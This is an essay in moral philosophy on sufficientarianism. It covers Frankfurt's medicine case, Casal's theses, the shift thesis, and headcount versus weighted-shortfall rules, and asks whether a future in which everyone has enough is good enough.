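# Sufficientarianism and the shift thesis: is a future in which everyone has enough good enough?

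## What sufficientarianism claims, and what it means to test a future by it

Sufficientarianism is a family of views in moral and political philosophy on which having enough has moral importance of its own. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known early statement of it in 1987, arguing that what matters morally about money is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, gives the usual short version, that justice requires that everyone has enough. Timmer also lists fields in which philosophers have since applied the idea, including healthcare, education and climate ethics. Its main rivals are egalitarianism, prioritarianism and utilitarianism.

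The dispute between them starts from a widely shared judgement. Axelsen, Nielsen and Vandamme (2017), in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal symposium, observe that most people would think a world unjust if some starved while others took champagne showers. They then ask whether the injustice lies in the hunger or in the gap between the starving and the rich.

### Two societies, and then a third

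Two imaginary societies, Lowland and Highland, have the same number of people. Everyone in Lowland lives at a level of 60. In Highland, half the people live at 101 and the other half at 200. In this example, 100 is enough. These levels measure how well people's lives go, and each unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it. The philosopher Derek Parfit adopts this convention in *Equality or Priority?* because the same sum of money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If the units measured money, we couldn't tell special concern for the badly off from a wish to do the most good.

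An egalitarian, in Parfit's sense, thinks it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Lowland has no inequality, so it is the better society in that respect, and someone who cared only about equality would choose it. Most egalitarians also think it is better when people are better off. They would choose Highland, where even the poorer half is far better off than everyone in Lowland, but still count its inequality against it. Critics object that, on this view, a disaster that reduced everyone in Highland to 60 would be good in one respect, although it helped nobody. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

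A utilitarian adds up welfare and ignores who has it. Highland averages 150.5 and Lowland 60, which settles the matter.

A prioritarian thinks a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. This view also favours Highland, since everyone there is better off than anyone in Lowland. The gap between Highland's two halves is no objection in itself, because only each person's own level counts. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude. People up a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

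For a sufficientarian the important fact is the line at 100. Everyone in Lowland falls short of it and everyone in Highland clears it.

So all four can choose Highland, and in practice they often agree. Paula Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, imagines a choice between feeding a starving stranger and feeding one who is only slightly hungry. A utilitarian feeds the starving stranger if the food would do that stranger more good, a prioritarian because that stranger is worse off, an egalitarian to narrow the gap between the two, and a sufficientarian because that stranger is further from having enough.

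The views differ once we add a third society, Midland, where everyone lives at 150. (Parfit uses the same figures for a comparison of his own.) Moving from Midland to Highland would give half the people 50 units and take 49 from the other half, so the utilitarian slightly prefers Highland. The egalitarian prefers Midland, which has no inequality and almost the same total. The prioritarian does too, unless the extra weight for the worse off is very slight, because the people who lose 49 units would be left at 101. On the strongest form of sufficientarianism, the two distributions are equally good, because even a person at 101 has enough.

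### Enough of what, and how much

The line at 100 is a threshold, the level of some good at which a person counts as having enough. That good is called the currency. Frankfurt's currency was money, and on his account a person has enough of it when he is content with what he has, or could reasonably be. *Enough is too much* (Knight 2021) says that later writers have mostly preferred welfare or capabilities. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, such as to live a life of normal length. Writers also disagree about where the threshold falls. Some put it at contentment, some at the point where compassion for a person would no longer be appropriate, and some at a life with dignity. Other versions set a separate threshold for each important area of life, and a person has enough only if he reaches all of them.

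Whether a person has enough can depend on the choice of currency and level. Someone with plenty of money but bad health may be above a threshold for money and below one for health. The claim that everyone has enough is therefore incomplete until we specify the currency and the level.

However, a view can include a threshold without being sufficientarian. Knight imagines people who need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and for whom any further pills are only decorative. A utilitarian would care about the hundredth pill as much as anyone because it removes pain, and egalitarians and prioritarians would have their own reasons to care. None of them needs a principle about having enough. What distinguishes sufficientarians is their claim that reaching the threshold matters for its own sake, so the other reasons don't fully explain why it matters.

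### Casal's two theses and the shift

For almost twenty years the debate has relied on a distinction between a positive and a negative thesis, which Casal drew in her 2007 article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough*. The positive thesis, in the passage that Knight quotes, is that it matters whether people are above some threshold and "free from deprivation". The negative thesis "denies the relevance of certain additional distributive requirements", as Farrelly summarises it in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007). Casal specifies these requirements when she calls the negative thesis a "rejection of egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning at least above some critical threshold" (quoted in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*).

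A person can accept the positive thesis without the negative one. Casal notes that few authors entirely reject the positive thesis, and an egalitarian or a prioritarian can accept it as one principle among several. The dispute is over the negative thesis, which Casal herself thinks indefensible among people of the same generation. Upper-limit sufficientarianism, the view on which Highland and Midland are equally good, combines the two theses.

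The negative thesis rules out egalitarian and prioritarian reasons above the line, but it need not rule out the reason that more welfare is better than less. Knight points out that even Frankfurt's doctrine allows further goals, such as the greatest total welfare, provided that they come after sufficiency. Someone could therefore hold both of Casal's theses and still prefer Highland for its extra half unit per person. This matters little when Highland and Midland are so close. It would matter a great deal in a choice between a society with everyone at 101 and one with everyone at 10,000, and the negative thesis alone does not settle that choice.

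The political philosopher Liam Shields proposed replacing the negative thesis with a weaker claim, the shift thesis. It holds that once people have enough, our reasons for benefiting them further change. Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, treats this as shorthand for a technical claim about how the weight of those reasons falls. The change can take many forms. For example, some reasons may no longer apply while others still do, or the remaining reasons may weigh less against other concerns.

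Upper-limit sufficientarianism is a special case of the shift thesis. It holds that some set of distributive reasons applies to people below the threshold and none applies above it, which is still a change in reasons. Shields makes this point to counter the impression that the two definitions compete, and Timmer agrees that the negative thesis is, strictly, a specification of the shift thesis. Anyone who accepts both the positive and negative theses therefore accepts a shift, but it is possible to accept a shift and reject the negative thesis. For example, someone might want everyone brought up to 100 first and then object to Highland's gap on egalitarian grounds. Someone else might give extra weight to the worse off at every level, with a sudden drop in that weight at 100. The shift thesis excludes only a rule that treats benefits above the threshold exactly as it treats benefits below it.

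None of this settles how much priority people below the line should have over people above it. Many sufficientarians give those below lexical priority, which means that lifting one person from 99 to 100 comes before a gain of any size to any number of people who already have enough. Knight thinks this excessive and suggests that sufficientarians treat having enough as one weighty aim among others. Shields does not find lexical priority plausible either. The disagreement matters for ranking whole futures, because under lexical priority a splendid future in which one person falls short ranks below a drab one in which nobody does.

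### Three questions that "enough" can answer

Philosophers who ask whether people have enough are not always asking the same thing. Knight remarks that authors have presented sufficiency as a theory of justice, of the value of outcomes, of the ethics of distribution and of morality at large, and expects arguments about justice to convert easily into the other terms. The conversion is less easy when the thing under judgement is a future, and there it helps to keep three questions apart:

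- Justice: what must people and institutions do when they distribute goods?
- Ranking: which of two outcomes is better?
- Acceptability: does an outcome pass a minimum standard, whether or not a better one was possible?

Parfit's case of the Divided World shows how someone can rank one outcome below another without calling it unjust. Half the world's people live at 100 and half at 200, but nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, and neither half knows that the other exists. The alternative is a world with everyone at 145. If injustice always involves wrongdoing, the inequality in the first world is not unjust, because nobody produced or maintained it on purpose. A person may still think that world the worse outcome. The same reasoning applies to sufficiency. If the poorer half lived at 70 instead of 100, they would lack enough, although nobody who could have helped them knew of them. It would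 be strange to deny that this makes the outcome worse, even though it would also be strange to blame the other half for it.

Sufficientarians developed their theory mainly to say what justice requires. Timmer defines it in those terms, and Shields's 2016 book is subtitled *Sufficiency as a Demand of Justice*. But some authors use the idea to rank outcomes. Timmer cites Dale Dorsey, who holds that a state of affairs in which more people reach the basic minimum is better than one in which fewer do, regardless of how people fare above or below it.

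Whether a future is acceptable is a separate question from how it ranks, since the best available outcome may still be dreadful. A pass mark tests acceptability, but it does not rank the outcomes that pass. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb that uses a pass mark. The rule, which he calls Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Bostrom's pass mark applies to a future as a whole, whereas a sufficiency threshold applies to each person, so a future could be OK in his sense while some of the people in it lacked enough.

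*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example of how a pass mark can mislead when it is used to rank options. Governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would reduce the risk that terrorists with advanced bioweapons kill everyone this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times, because of lost diversity and tighter authoritarian control. If civilisation without the world government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours forming the government, because it counts only the chance of passing and ignores how good the passing futures are. The percentages are stipulated, and an extinction risk above 5% would give the world government the higher expected value, but the example shows that the option most likely to pass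 can have the lower expected value.

Judging a whole future means asking how it ranks and whether it is acceptable. Someone who calls a future good, or good enough, is assessing an outcome, though people in that future will still owe one another justice, and it may matter how they came to live as they do. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, is about outcomes in this sense and leaves aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. In one of the essays, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill describe the best feasible future as the one humanity would reach at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future has at least half the value of that best feasible future.

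A future can be acceptable by this measure and still fall far short of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humanity could avoid the obvious catastrophes, become materially abundant, give everyone most of what they want for themselves, and yet miss most of what it could have achieved. Such a future might be wonderful in absolute terms. A sufficientarian can accept this and reply that gains to people who already have enough are not worth much. Whether that reply is right depends on how our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough, and on whether principles for distributing goods among a fixed group of people also apply to choosing between futures.

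The choice may not stay open for long. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, values, institutions and the distribution of power could become effectively permanent when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If everyone after AGI has enough, how much is still at stake?

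## Forty units of medicine for ten people: Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency

Frankfurt set out the doctrine of sufficiency in a 1987 paper in the journal *Ethics*. In a retrospective in the same journal, *On Harry Frankfurt's "Equality as a Moral Ideal"*, Mulligan (2015) calls the doctrine a standard objection to egalitarianism. Also in 2015, Frankfurt published a revised version of his paper, *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal*, as the first part of his book *On Inequality*. In the original he had written that, once nobody lacked enough, differences in how much people had would not matter morally. In the revision he softened this important line, writing only that such differences would be of "no special or deliberate concern".

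Both versions attack what Frankfurt calls economic egalitarianism, the view that it is desirable for everyone to have the same income and wealth. Both use the same example.

### The case, and the forty-first unit

Ten people each need at least five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. Equal shares would give each person four units, and everyone would die. If eight people got five units each, they would live and the other two would die. Frankfurt thinks it would be "morally grotesque" to insist on equal shares here.

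He also uses the case against the rule that some may be better off than others only when this benefits the worst off. The two who die gain nothing from the survival of the other eight, so the rule, read strictly, forbids saving anyone. (A version that breaks ties by looking at the next worst off would allow it.)

So far the case does not favour sufficiency over its other rivals. Frankfurt uses it to show that an equal distribution can produce the lowest total utility, and a utilitarian would therefore save the eight. A prioritarian would save them too, and so would an egalitarian who also cares how well people fare. The example depends on scarcity, since with fifty units equal shares would save everyone.

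Frankfurt proposes handling such shortages by giving as many people as possible enough, which is the headcount rule. He then adds a forty-first unit, so that eight people have five units each, two have nothing, and one unit is left over. Frankfurt argues that this unit need not go to one of the two, because a person with nothing needs five units and will die with one. He therefore rejects the seemingly obvious principle that nobody should have more than enough while somebody else has less. In his view, we might as well keep the spare unit in reserve, throw it away, or give it to one of the eight as a kindness beyond what duty requires. Giving it to a dying person could even do harm if it only prolonged the dying.

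Frankfurt thinks the opposing principle is plausible only because we assume that extra resources always make a needy person better off. They usually do, and he accepts that people in need should generally come before people who are not, but he denies that extra resources always help. Rondel (2016), in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, grants the logical point but replies that moving closer to the threshold will almost always help. Someone with nearly enough food is far better off than someone with chronic malnutrition. Frankfurt leaves room for this reply, since he says that a person who gets closer to the threshold may become more likely to cross it, or may benefit without crossing it. The forty-first unit is useless only because the example stipulates that one unit cannot save anyone. If it could keep a patient alive until the next delivery, Frankfurt would have a reason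 to give it to that patient.

### Utility thresholds and the value of another dollar

For a patient who already has four units of medicine, the fifth is worth more than the other four together. Frankfurt calls a point like this a utility threshold. He uses the idea against an argument for equal incomes that he attributes to the economist Abba Lerner. The argument has two premises:

- Each extra dollar brings a person less utility than the one before.
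- Everyone gets the same utility from the same amount of money.

If both are true, moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one adds more utility than it removes, and total utility is highest when everyone has the same amount.

Frankfurt rejects both premises. The second is false because some people enjoy things more than others do, and because illness and disability can limit how much satisfaction a person gets. He also warns that redistribution could raise the price of goods that poor people start to buy, which would hurt people in the middle.

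Against the first premise, Frankfurt argues that people tire of particular goods but need not tire of money, because it can always buy something else. Some pleasures also grow with practice, and some goods are worth much more together than apart. His example is a man who loves buttered popcorn but gets little from plain popcorn and even less from butter alone. If plain popcorn is worth 1 to him and buttered popcorn 10, and the popcorn and the butter cost a dollar each, his first dollar brings him 1 and his second brings him 9. Similarly, the last dollar saved towards something expensive may bring more than all the earlier ones, and the last item in a collection may please the collector more than any of the others.

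Lerner argued that a rational consumer buys the most satisfying things first, so any extra income can only go on things the consumer had previously rejected. Frankfurt replies that the consumer may have gone without those things only because they cost too much.

These examples refute the claim that the marginal utility of money always falls. They don't show how often it rises, and a supporter of redistribution needs only the weaker claim that a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Utility thresholds can even support redistribution, since a family a few dollars short of the rent may gain a great deal from a small transfer.

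### Why inequality troubles people

Frankfurt still has to explain why so many people find large inequalities offensive. He suspects that when we see people much worse off than ourselves, we are disturbed that they have too little, and we mistake this for a concern about the gap. As evidence, he says that the gap between the well-to-do and the extremely rich does not disturb us. He also observes that many egalitarians who think they have roughly enough money do not much mind that others have more.

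He thinks the mistake is harmful because a person who judges his income by what others earn stops asking what he himself needs, which Frankfurt calls alienating. In the 2015 text, he also accuses the very rich of "economic gluttony", says that society should reduce excessive affluence as well as poverty, and supports laws to stop the rich from gaining improper political influence. He accepts that equality can be a useful means to other ends, and denies only that it matters for its own sake.

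### What Frankfurt means by enough

"Enough" can mean a limit, as when an angry person says "I've had enough!" It can also mean that someone has met a standard, with no suggestion that more would be bad. Frankfurt uses the word in the second sense. He holds that a person has enough money if they are content with what they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be.

A person can meet this standard in two ways. He may not be unhappy at all, or he may be unhappy for reasons that more money would do little to change, such as a lack of love or a sense that life has no meaning.

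Frankfurt sets the standard well above survival. People are not usually content to live on the brink, and he says that a person with barely enough does not have enough in his sense. Someone who does have enough may still welcome more money. It may bring him pleasure and make his life better in that respect, and he may even give up some leisure to get it. But he has no active interest in having more. He does not resent his situation or make any great effort to improve it.

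Some readers will find this irrational, because they think a rational person would want as much satisfaction as possible. Frankfurt answers that being satisfied is itself a good reason not to look for something better. If a man deeply and happily loves a woman who is altogether worthy, we don't criticise him because he might have done even better. Mulligan goes further and says that someone who has something good that many others lack has a moral responsibility to appreciate it.

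This is a plausible account of how a person may run his own life, but it is less clear what it implies for someone else deciding where resources should go. If more money would still improve the contented person's life, as Frankfurt says it might, then others have at least some reason to provide it, even though he has no great interest in pursuing it. His contentment may mean that this reason is weak, but not that there is none.

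### A case about survival and a claim about contentment

In the medicine case, five units keep a person alive, but by Frankfurt's own account, a person needs more than survival to have enough. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, bases his main criticism on this difference.

Chung gives each of the ten people two thresholds. Everyone needs five units to survive, but the amounts they need to be reasonably content differ: 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. There are still forty units. If the aim is to maximise the number of people who have enough in Frankfurt's sense, the best plan is to make the six people with the lowest contentment thresholds reasonably content, which uses all forty units.

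| How the forty units go | People who survive | People who are content |
|---|---|---|
| Four to each of ten people | 0 | 0 |
| Five to each of eight people | 8 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 to six people | 6 | 6 |

Under the doctrine, we should therefore choose the third plan, in which two more people die so that six can be content. Chung finds this very hard to defend, and few readers will disagree.

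Frankfurt seems to have anticipated the problem in the 1987 paper, where he wrote that maximising the number who have enough is "especially compelling" when having enough coincides with avoiding a catastrophic harm, as in the medicine case. The 2015 version omits this sentence. A defender could say that the two passages have different subjects, since five units are enough medicine to stay alive, whereas contentment is the test for having enough money. This removes the contradiction, but it leaves the medicine case lending little support to the doctrine about money. The case shows that a threshold can matter enormously when it separates life from death, but it gives us no reason to think that the point at which a person stops actively wanting more matters in the same way.

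Chung considers two repairs. The first, from Robert Huseby, sets one threshold at survival and another at contentment, and gives strong priority to people below the lower one. This saves eight people. Chung objects that it can waste resources. Suppose one person has the seven units he needs to be content, another has nothing and needs five to live, and one unit is left over. Huseby gives people below the upper threshold absolute priority over people above it, so the unit must go to the second person, who dies anyway. But this objection is weak if the priority applies to benefits rather than units of medicine, because the spare unit brings the second person no benefit.

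The second repair is to maximise the number of people who have enough unless doing so would violate a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. "Do not let more people die than necessary" might be such a principle. Chung points out that egalitarians could add the same condition and would then also save eight. If so, the medicine case no longer gives us a reason to prefer sufficiency to equality.

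### Nagel's two children

Chung's other criticism concerns an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which Frankfurt tries to use to support his own view. A family with one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability must choose between moving to the city and moving to the suburbs. In the city, the disabled child would have better medical care and schooling and be less miserable, though still not happy, while the healthy child would find life disagreeable. In the suburbs, the healthy child would thrive, but the disabled child would go without this help. The healthy child would gain more from the suburbs than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel says that moving to the city is the egalitarian choice, because the disabled child's needs are more urgent. Frankfurt agrees that they are more urgent, but says this is because the child's condition is bad in absolute terms,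 not because it is worse than the other child's.

Chung replies that Frankfurt's doctrine implies that the family should move to the suburbs, where the healthy child has enough. In the city neither child does, because the healthy child is no longer content and the disabled child is still below the threshold. Chung then changes the example so that the healthy child would be content in either place. One child now has enough wherever the family moves, but Chung argues that the doctrine still gives no reason to choose the city, because moving the disabled child closer to the threshold would be like giving the forty-first unit to someone who will die anyway.

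This comparison is unfair to Frankfurt. He thinks the forty-first unit need not go to a dying person because it would do that person no good. The city would help the disabled child somewhat, and Frankfurt accepts that a benefit can be real even if it leaves someone below a threshold. He can therefore choose the city in the changed example.

Nagel's original version is harder for Frankfurt. To choose the city, he must say that making one child less miserable can matter more than keeping the other child content, and the headcount rule does not allow this. A sufficientarian could give extra weight to the worse off among people below the threshold and none to anyone above it, so Chung goes too far in saying that a doctrine which gives this kind of weight to the worse off has virtually collapsed into prioritarianism. But Frankfurt would then need a rule for weighing gains and losses below the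 threshold, and he does not provide one.

### From money to welfare

Frankfurt's doctrine is about money. Rondel observes that hardly anyone defends the view it opposes, since egalitarians almost never say that money is what people should have equal amounts of. In the second part of *On Inequality*, Frankfurt extends his attack, saying that equality of welfare, opportunity, respect or rights is not valuable in itself either. Even if he is right, this does not show that there is a level of welfare at which people have enough.

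Frankfurt's main arguments do not transfer easily from money to welfare. Money is useful only for what it brings, so beyond some point more of it may no longer make someone less unhappy. But more welfare is always an improvement, because welfare is a measure of how well a person's life goes. His argument from utility thresholds has the same problem. Four units of medicine may be worth no more than none, but four units of welfare are by definition worth four units. The medicine case shows that resources can turn into welfare in sudden jumps, but not that welfare itself has a threshold.

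Frankfurt makes one claim that applies directly to welfare, which is that reasonable people can be satisfied with the amount of satisfaction in their lives, even when they know they could have more. A sufficientarian about welfare could build on this and say that a person has enough when he reasonably finds his life good enough. This is a different standard from having enough money. Someone wretched with grief may have enough money on Frankfurt's test, but he would not call his life good enough. So a society in which everyone has enough money could still contain a great deal of misery.

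### Contentment with too little

Rondel argues that contentment can set the threshold too high, as it does for a tycoon who still wants more. It can also set the threshold too low, as it does for a sharecropper imagined by Robert Goodin, who is trapped by debt and satisfied with his position only because he doesn't know that wages are higher in the North.

Frankfurt can answer the first example by saying that the tycoon could reasonably be content, even though he isn't. The sharecropper example is harder to answer. Frankfurt wants contentment to rest on an intelligent appraisal of one's life, and he recognises that some people are content only because they are dull or servile. But he also says that a reasonable person need not compare his life with the alternatives. Without that comparison, it is hard to explain what is wrong with the sharecropper's contentment.

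Frankfurt knew that people often adapt their desires to poor circumstances. He discussed this in a footnote in 1987 and moved it into the main text in 2015. He warns that discouragement may lead people to settle for too little, so we can't assume that a life is fulfilling just because the person living it doesn't complain. But he adds that such adaptation is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. This is sensible, since nearly everyone adjusts to what is possible, but it doesn't tell us how to distinguish good adaptation from bad.

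Some sufficientarians avoid the problem by defining "enough" in other ways. The philosopher Jay Zameska lists autonomy and the conditions of freedom among the later proposals. Others still rely on people's own judgements of their lives. In 2023, Ben Davies defended thresholds that differ between individuals, including one based on whether a person finds life tolerable. He argues that a single threshold based on universal goods is either too low or fails to accommodate people with significant cognitive disabilities.

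The problem becomes more serious if people can choose what they or their children will be content with. In Forethought's 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that future people could engineer their preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". Everyone would then have enough by the standard of contentment, although nobody's circumstances had improved.

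Lowering what people need is not always bad. If all ten people in Chung's example could be content with five units, forty units would leave eight people alive and content instead of six. But a rich society might change people's desires because that is cheaper than giving them better lives. Their contentment would probably still pass Frankfurt's test of reasonableness, which is whether a person can approve of his life in light of what is important to him, because someone else has already decided what that will be.

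Whether these people lack anything depends on what makes a life go well. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. Such a future could be excellent if only conscious experience matters, but it would lack almost everything of value if knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty matter in themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the possibility that it is wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If so, a being could be entirely content and still have a complaint against its owner.

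## One person just below the line and five far below it: how to count those who lack enough

Under Frankfurt's headcount rule, we should bring as many people as possible up to the threshold, but the rule gives no guidance about people who will stay below it. In his medicine case this hardly matters, since anyone who gets fewer than five units dies. Usually, though, people can fall short of enough by a little or by a lot.

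Suppose six people are below a welfare threshold of 10. One is at 9 and the other five are at 2. We can raise the one to 10 or each of the five to 8, but we can't do both.

### Heads, shortfalls and weighted shortfalls

The headcount rule favours helping the one, because one person would then have enough, whereas nobody would if we helped the five. Yet the five would gain 30 units between them, and the one would gain only one.

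The shortfall rule is to minimise the total amount by which people fall below the threshold. The one person starts 1 unit short and the five start 8 units short each, so the total shortfall is 41 units. Helping the one reduces this total by 1 and helping the five reduces it by 30, so under this rule we should help the five.

The shortfall rule gives a unit the same value for everyone below the line. A weighted shortfall rule gives it more value the further below the line its recipient is. A simple version squares each person's shortfall before adding up the results, so someone 8 units short counts for 64 and someone 1 unit short counts for 1.

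| | People with enough | Total shortfall | Total of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| We help nobody | 0 | 41 | 321 |
| We raise one person from 9 to 10 | 1 | 40 | 320 |
| We raise five people from 2 to 8 | 0 | 11 | 21 |

The plain and weighted rules agree in this case but can disagree in others. Suppose we can raise one person from 7 to 10 or another from 2 to 4. The plain rule favours the person at 7, who would gain 3 units, over the person at 2, who would gain 2. Squaring the shortfalls puts the person at 2 first, because helping them reduces the total by 28, compared with 9 for the person at 7.

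A more extreme rule ranks outcomes by the largest shortfall alone, using the next largest to break ties. Under this rule, raising one person from 2 to 3 is better than raising any number of people from 3 to 10. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, work out which conditions lead to this rule and which lead to the plain shortfall rule.

Basili and colleagues also separate two uses of the word "enough." We can use it to judge, yes or no, whether each person has enough, or to decide what to do when some people don't. A government could publish a headcount of people who lack enough to show how far it is from its goal, and still use the size of each person's shortfall to decide whom to help.

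### Upward transfers

The headcount rule can also require us to take from the worst off. Suppose there are only two people, one at 9 and one at 2, and having enough means having 10. If we move one unit from the poorer to the richer, they end up at 1 and 10, and one more person has enough. The rule would favour the transfer even if the poorer person had to lose both of his units to give the other person one.

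This is the objection from upward transfers. The economist John Roemer complained that the doctrine permits very large losses to a worse-off person to give someone better off a small gain. Knight lists Casal and the philosopher Richard Arneson among those who have also made this objection.

How bad the headcount rule looks depends on where the line is. In an example from Shields, 100 units make a person very well off and 1 unit leaves them extremely badly off. If the line is at 100, the rule favours raising one person from 99 to 100 over raising another from 1 to 99. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, agrees that this seems unjust, but thinks headcounting can be right when the threshold is very low, as when doctors can save only some of the people who will otherwise die.

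The objection applies to Frankfurt's rule as he stated it and to Dorsey, who also ranks outcomes by a headcount. It doesn't apply to sufficientarians such as Huseby and the philosopher Roger Crisp, who give people more priority the further they are below the line. Some defenders of sufficiency reject pure headcounting as strongly as its critics do. Benbaji (2005), in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, calls it "obviously unacceptable" because it implies that if two people can't reach the line, it doesn't matter whether one of them dies a painful death at the age of ten.

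The plain shortfall rule never favours taking a unit from a worse-off person to give one unit to someone better off, but it does favour the transfer if the better-off person gains more than the other loses. Suppose the line is at 10, and two people at 7 and 2 could instead be at 10 and 1. The total shortfall would drop from 11 to 9, so the change is an improvement under the plain rule. But the total of squared shortfalls would rise from 73 to 81, so it is worse under the weighted rule. A sufficientarian who finds upward transfers objectionable therefore has good reason to adopt some kind of weighting.

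### What a person must accept to arrive at the headcount rule

Economists have looked for a short list of conditions that only the headcount rule satisfies. Anyone who rejects the rule must then reject at least one of the conditions.

Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, consider a fixed group of people whose welfare runs from 0 to 1. Let *a* and *b* be two outcomes, α the threshold, and *n*(*a*, α) the number of people who are at α or above in *a*. The headcount rule is then:

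*a* is at least as good as *b* if and only if *n*(*a*, α) ≥ *n*(*b*, α).

They prove that this is the only complete and transitive ranking that meets four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if nobody is worse off in *a* than in *b*, then *a* is at least as good as *b*.
- Separability: people who are equally well off in both outcomes make no difference to which is better.
- Prioritarian threshold: there is a level β, between 0 and 1, such that having everyone at β is better than having one person below β and all the others at some shared level, however high.
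- Absolute individual improvement: suppose *a* is better than *b*. If we raise one person in *a* to the maximum, *a* is still at least as good as *b*, whatever we do to that same person's level in *b*.

The last condition has stronger consequences than it appears to. Suppose there are two people and β is 0.5. The prioritarian threshold condition implies that (0.5, 0.5) is better than (1, 0.4). If we raise the second person to 1 in both outcomes, absolute individual improvement implies that (0.5, 1) is at least as good as (1, 1). Monotonicity implies that (1, 1) is at least as good as (0.5, 1). The two outcomes are therefore equally good, and raising the first person from 0.5 to 1 has no value. This is stronger than Casal's negative thesis, which is compatible with more welfare being better than less. Further steps show that a gain below the line also has no value unless it takes someone across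 it.

Alcantud and colleagues also derive the rule from a liberal principle of noninterference, which can replace both monotonicity and absolute individual improvement. Suppose society prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b*, and one person's welfare then rises in both outcomes, or falls in both, while everyone else's stays the same. If that person is still better off in *a*, society should not switch to preferring *b*. The principle draws on John Stuart Mill's view that society should leave people alone in matters that affect only themselves.

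Neither derivation is meant to defend the rule, and Alcantud and colleagues give their own example of the rule favouring an upward transfer. With a threshold of 0.5, it prefers two people at 0.625 and 0 to the same two people at 0.375 and 0.25.

Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, reach the headcount rule without assuming a threshold or even a scale of welfare. They start with a ranking of allocations of bundles, which may contain food, clean water or anything else. The ranking must be complete, transitive and separable, and it must not depend on who gets which bundle. Under their new condition, sufficientarian judgment, if everyone starts with the same bundle and changing one person's bundle makes society worse, then a further change to one other person's bundle cannot make society better than it was after the first change.

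It follows that there can be at most two grades of bundle. Suppose there were low, middle and high grades. If everyone starts at middle and Alice drops to low, society becomes worse. Sufficientarian judgment then implies that raising Bob from middle to high can't help. But high is better than middle, so separability implies that raising Bob must help. The contradiction leaves at most two grades, which we can call enough and not enough, and a society does best by maximising the number of people with enough.

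Chambers and Ye present their condition as a way of putting the worst off first. It requires that Bob's gain never fully make up for Alice's loss, but also that his gain count for nothing, which is much harder to accept. They show that if we keep only the first requirement, a ranking for two people must put the worse-off person first and use the better-off person to break ties, and it can have as many grades as we like. So a person can give absolute priority to the worst off without accepting the headcount rule.

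### A fixed penalty for being below the line

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, describe a family of rules that has the weighted shortfall rule at one end and approaches the headcount rule at the other. (They also use these rules to compare populations of different sizes, but here the six people stay the same.) Let θ be the threshold and *u* the welfare of a person below it. In terms of shortfalls, that person adds this much to society's loss:

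*c* + *w*(θ − *u*)

The function *w* gives increasing weight to larger shortfalls, and *c* is a fixed penalty, zero or more, for being below the line. The outcome with the smaller total loss is better. Gains to people who have enough matter only when the totals are equal. In that case we compare the welfare of people at or above the line, and may give extra weight to the worse off among them. Under the pure headcount rule, such gains never matter, even to break a tie.

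We can use squared shortfalls for *w* and return to the six people. Helping the one leaves a total loss of 320 + 5*c*, because five people are still below the line. Helping the five leaves 21 + 6*c*. It is better to help the one only if *c* is greater than 299. That is a very large penalty, since raising someone from 2 to just under the line reduces the loss from their shortfall by only about 64. As *c* grows without limit, the headcount comes to determine every case in which the numbers of people with enough differ.

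Timmer's defence of headcounting is in effect an argument that *c* is positive. If having enough is valuable in itself, then an outcome in which one more person has enough is better in at least that way. Timmer thinks critics such as Shields have confused this modest claim with the claim that the headcount takes priority over everything else. A sufficientarian can agree that there is some reason to help the one and still choose to help the five.

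However, even a small penalty can make a transfer to someone worse off count as a change for the worse. Suppose that one person is at 10, another is at 2, and we move one unit from the first to the second. With no penalty, the loss falls from 64 to 50, so the transfer is an improvement. With a penalty of 20, the loss rises from 84 to 90, because two people now lack enough instead of one. Bossert and colleagues prove that if such transfers across the line are always to be improvements, *c* must be zero. Someone who thinks that crossing the line matters in itself should therefore expect to reject some of these transfers, but it is hard to see why a reasonable penalty would be anywhere near 299.

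### Lexical priority and the charge that it demands too much

Every rule in this family gives lexical priority to people below the threshold, so even the smallest gain below the line comes before any gain above it. Crisp and Huseby give absolute priority to people who lack enough welfare, and Martha Nussbaum makes a basic level of certain capabilities a necessary condition of justice.

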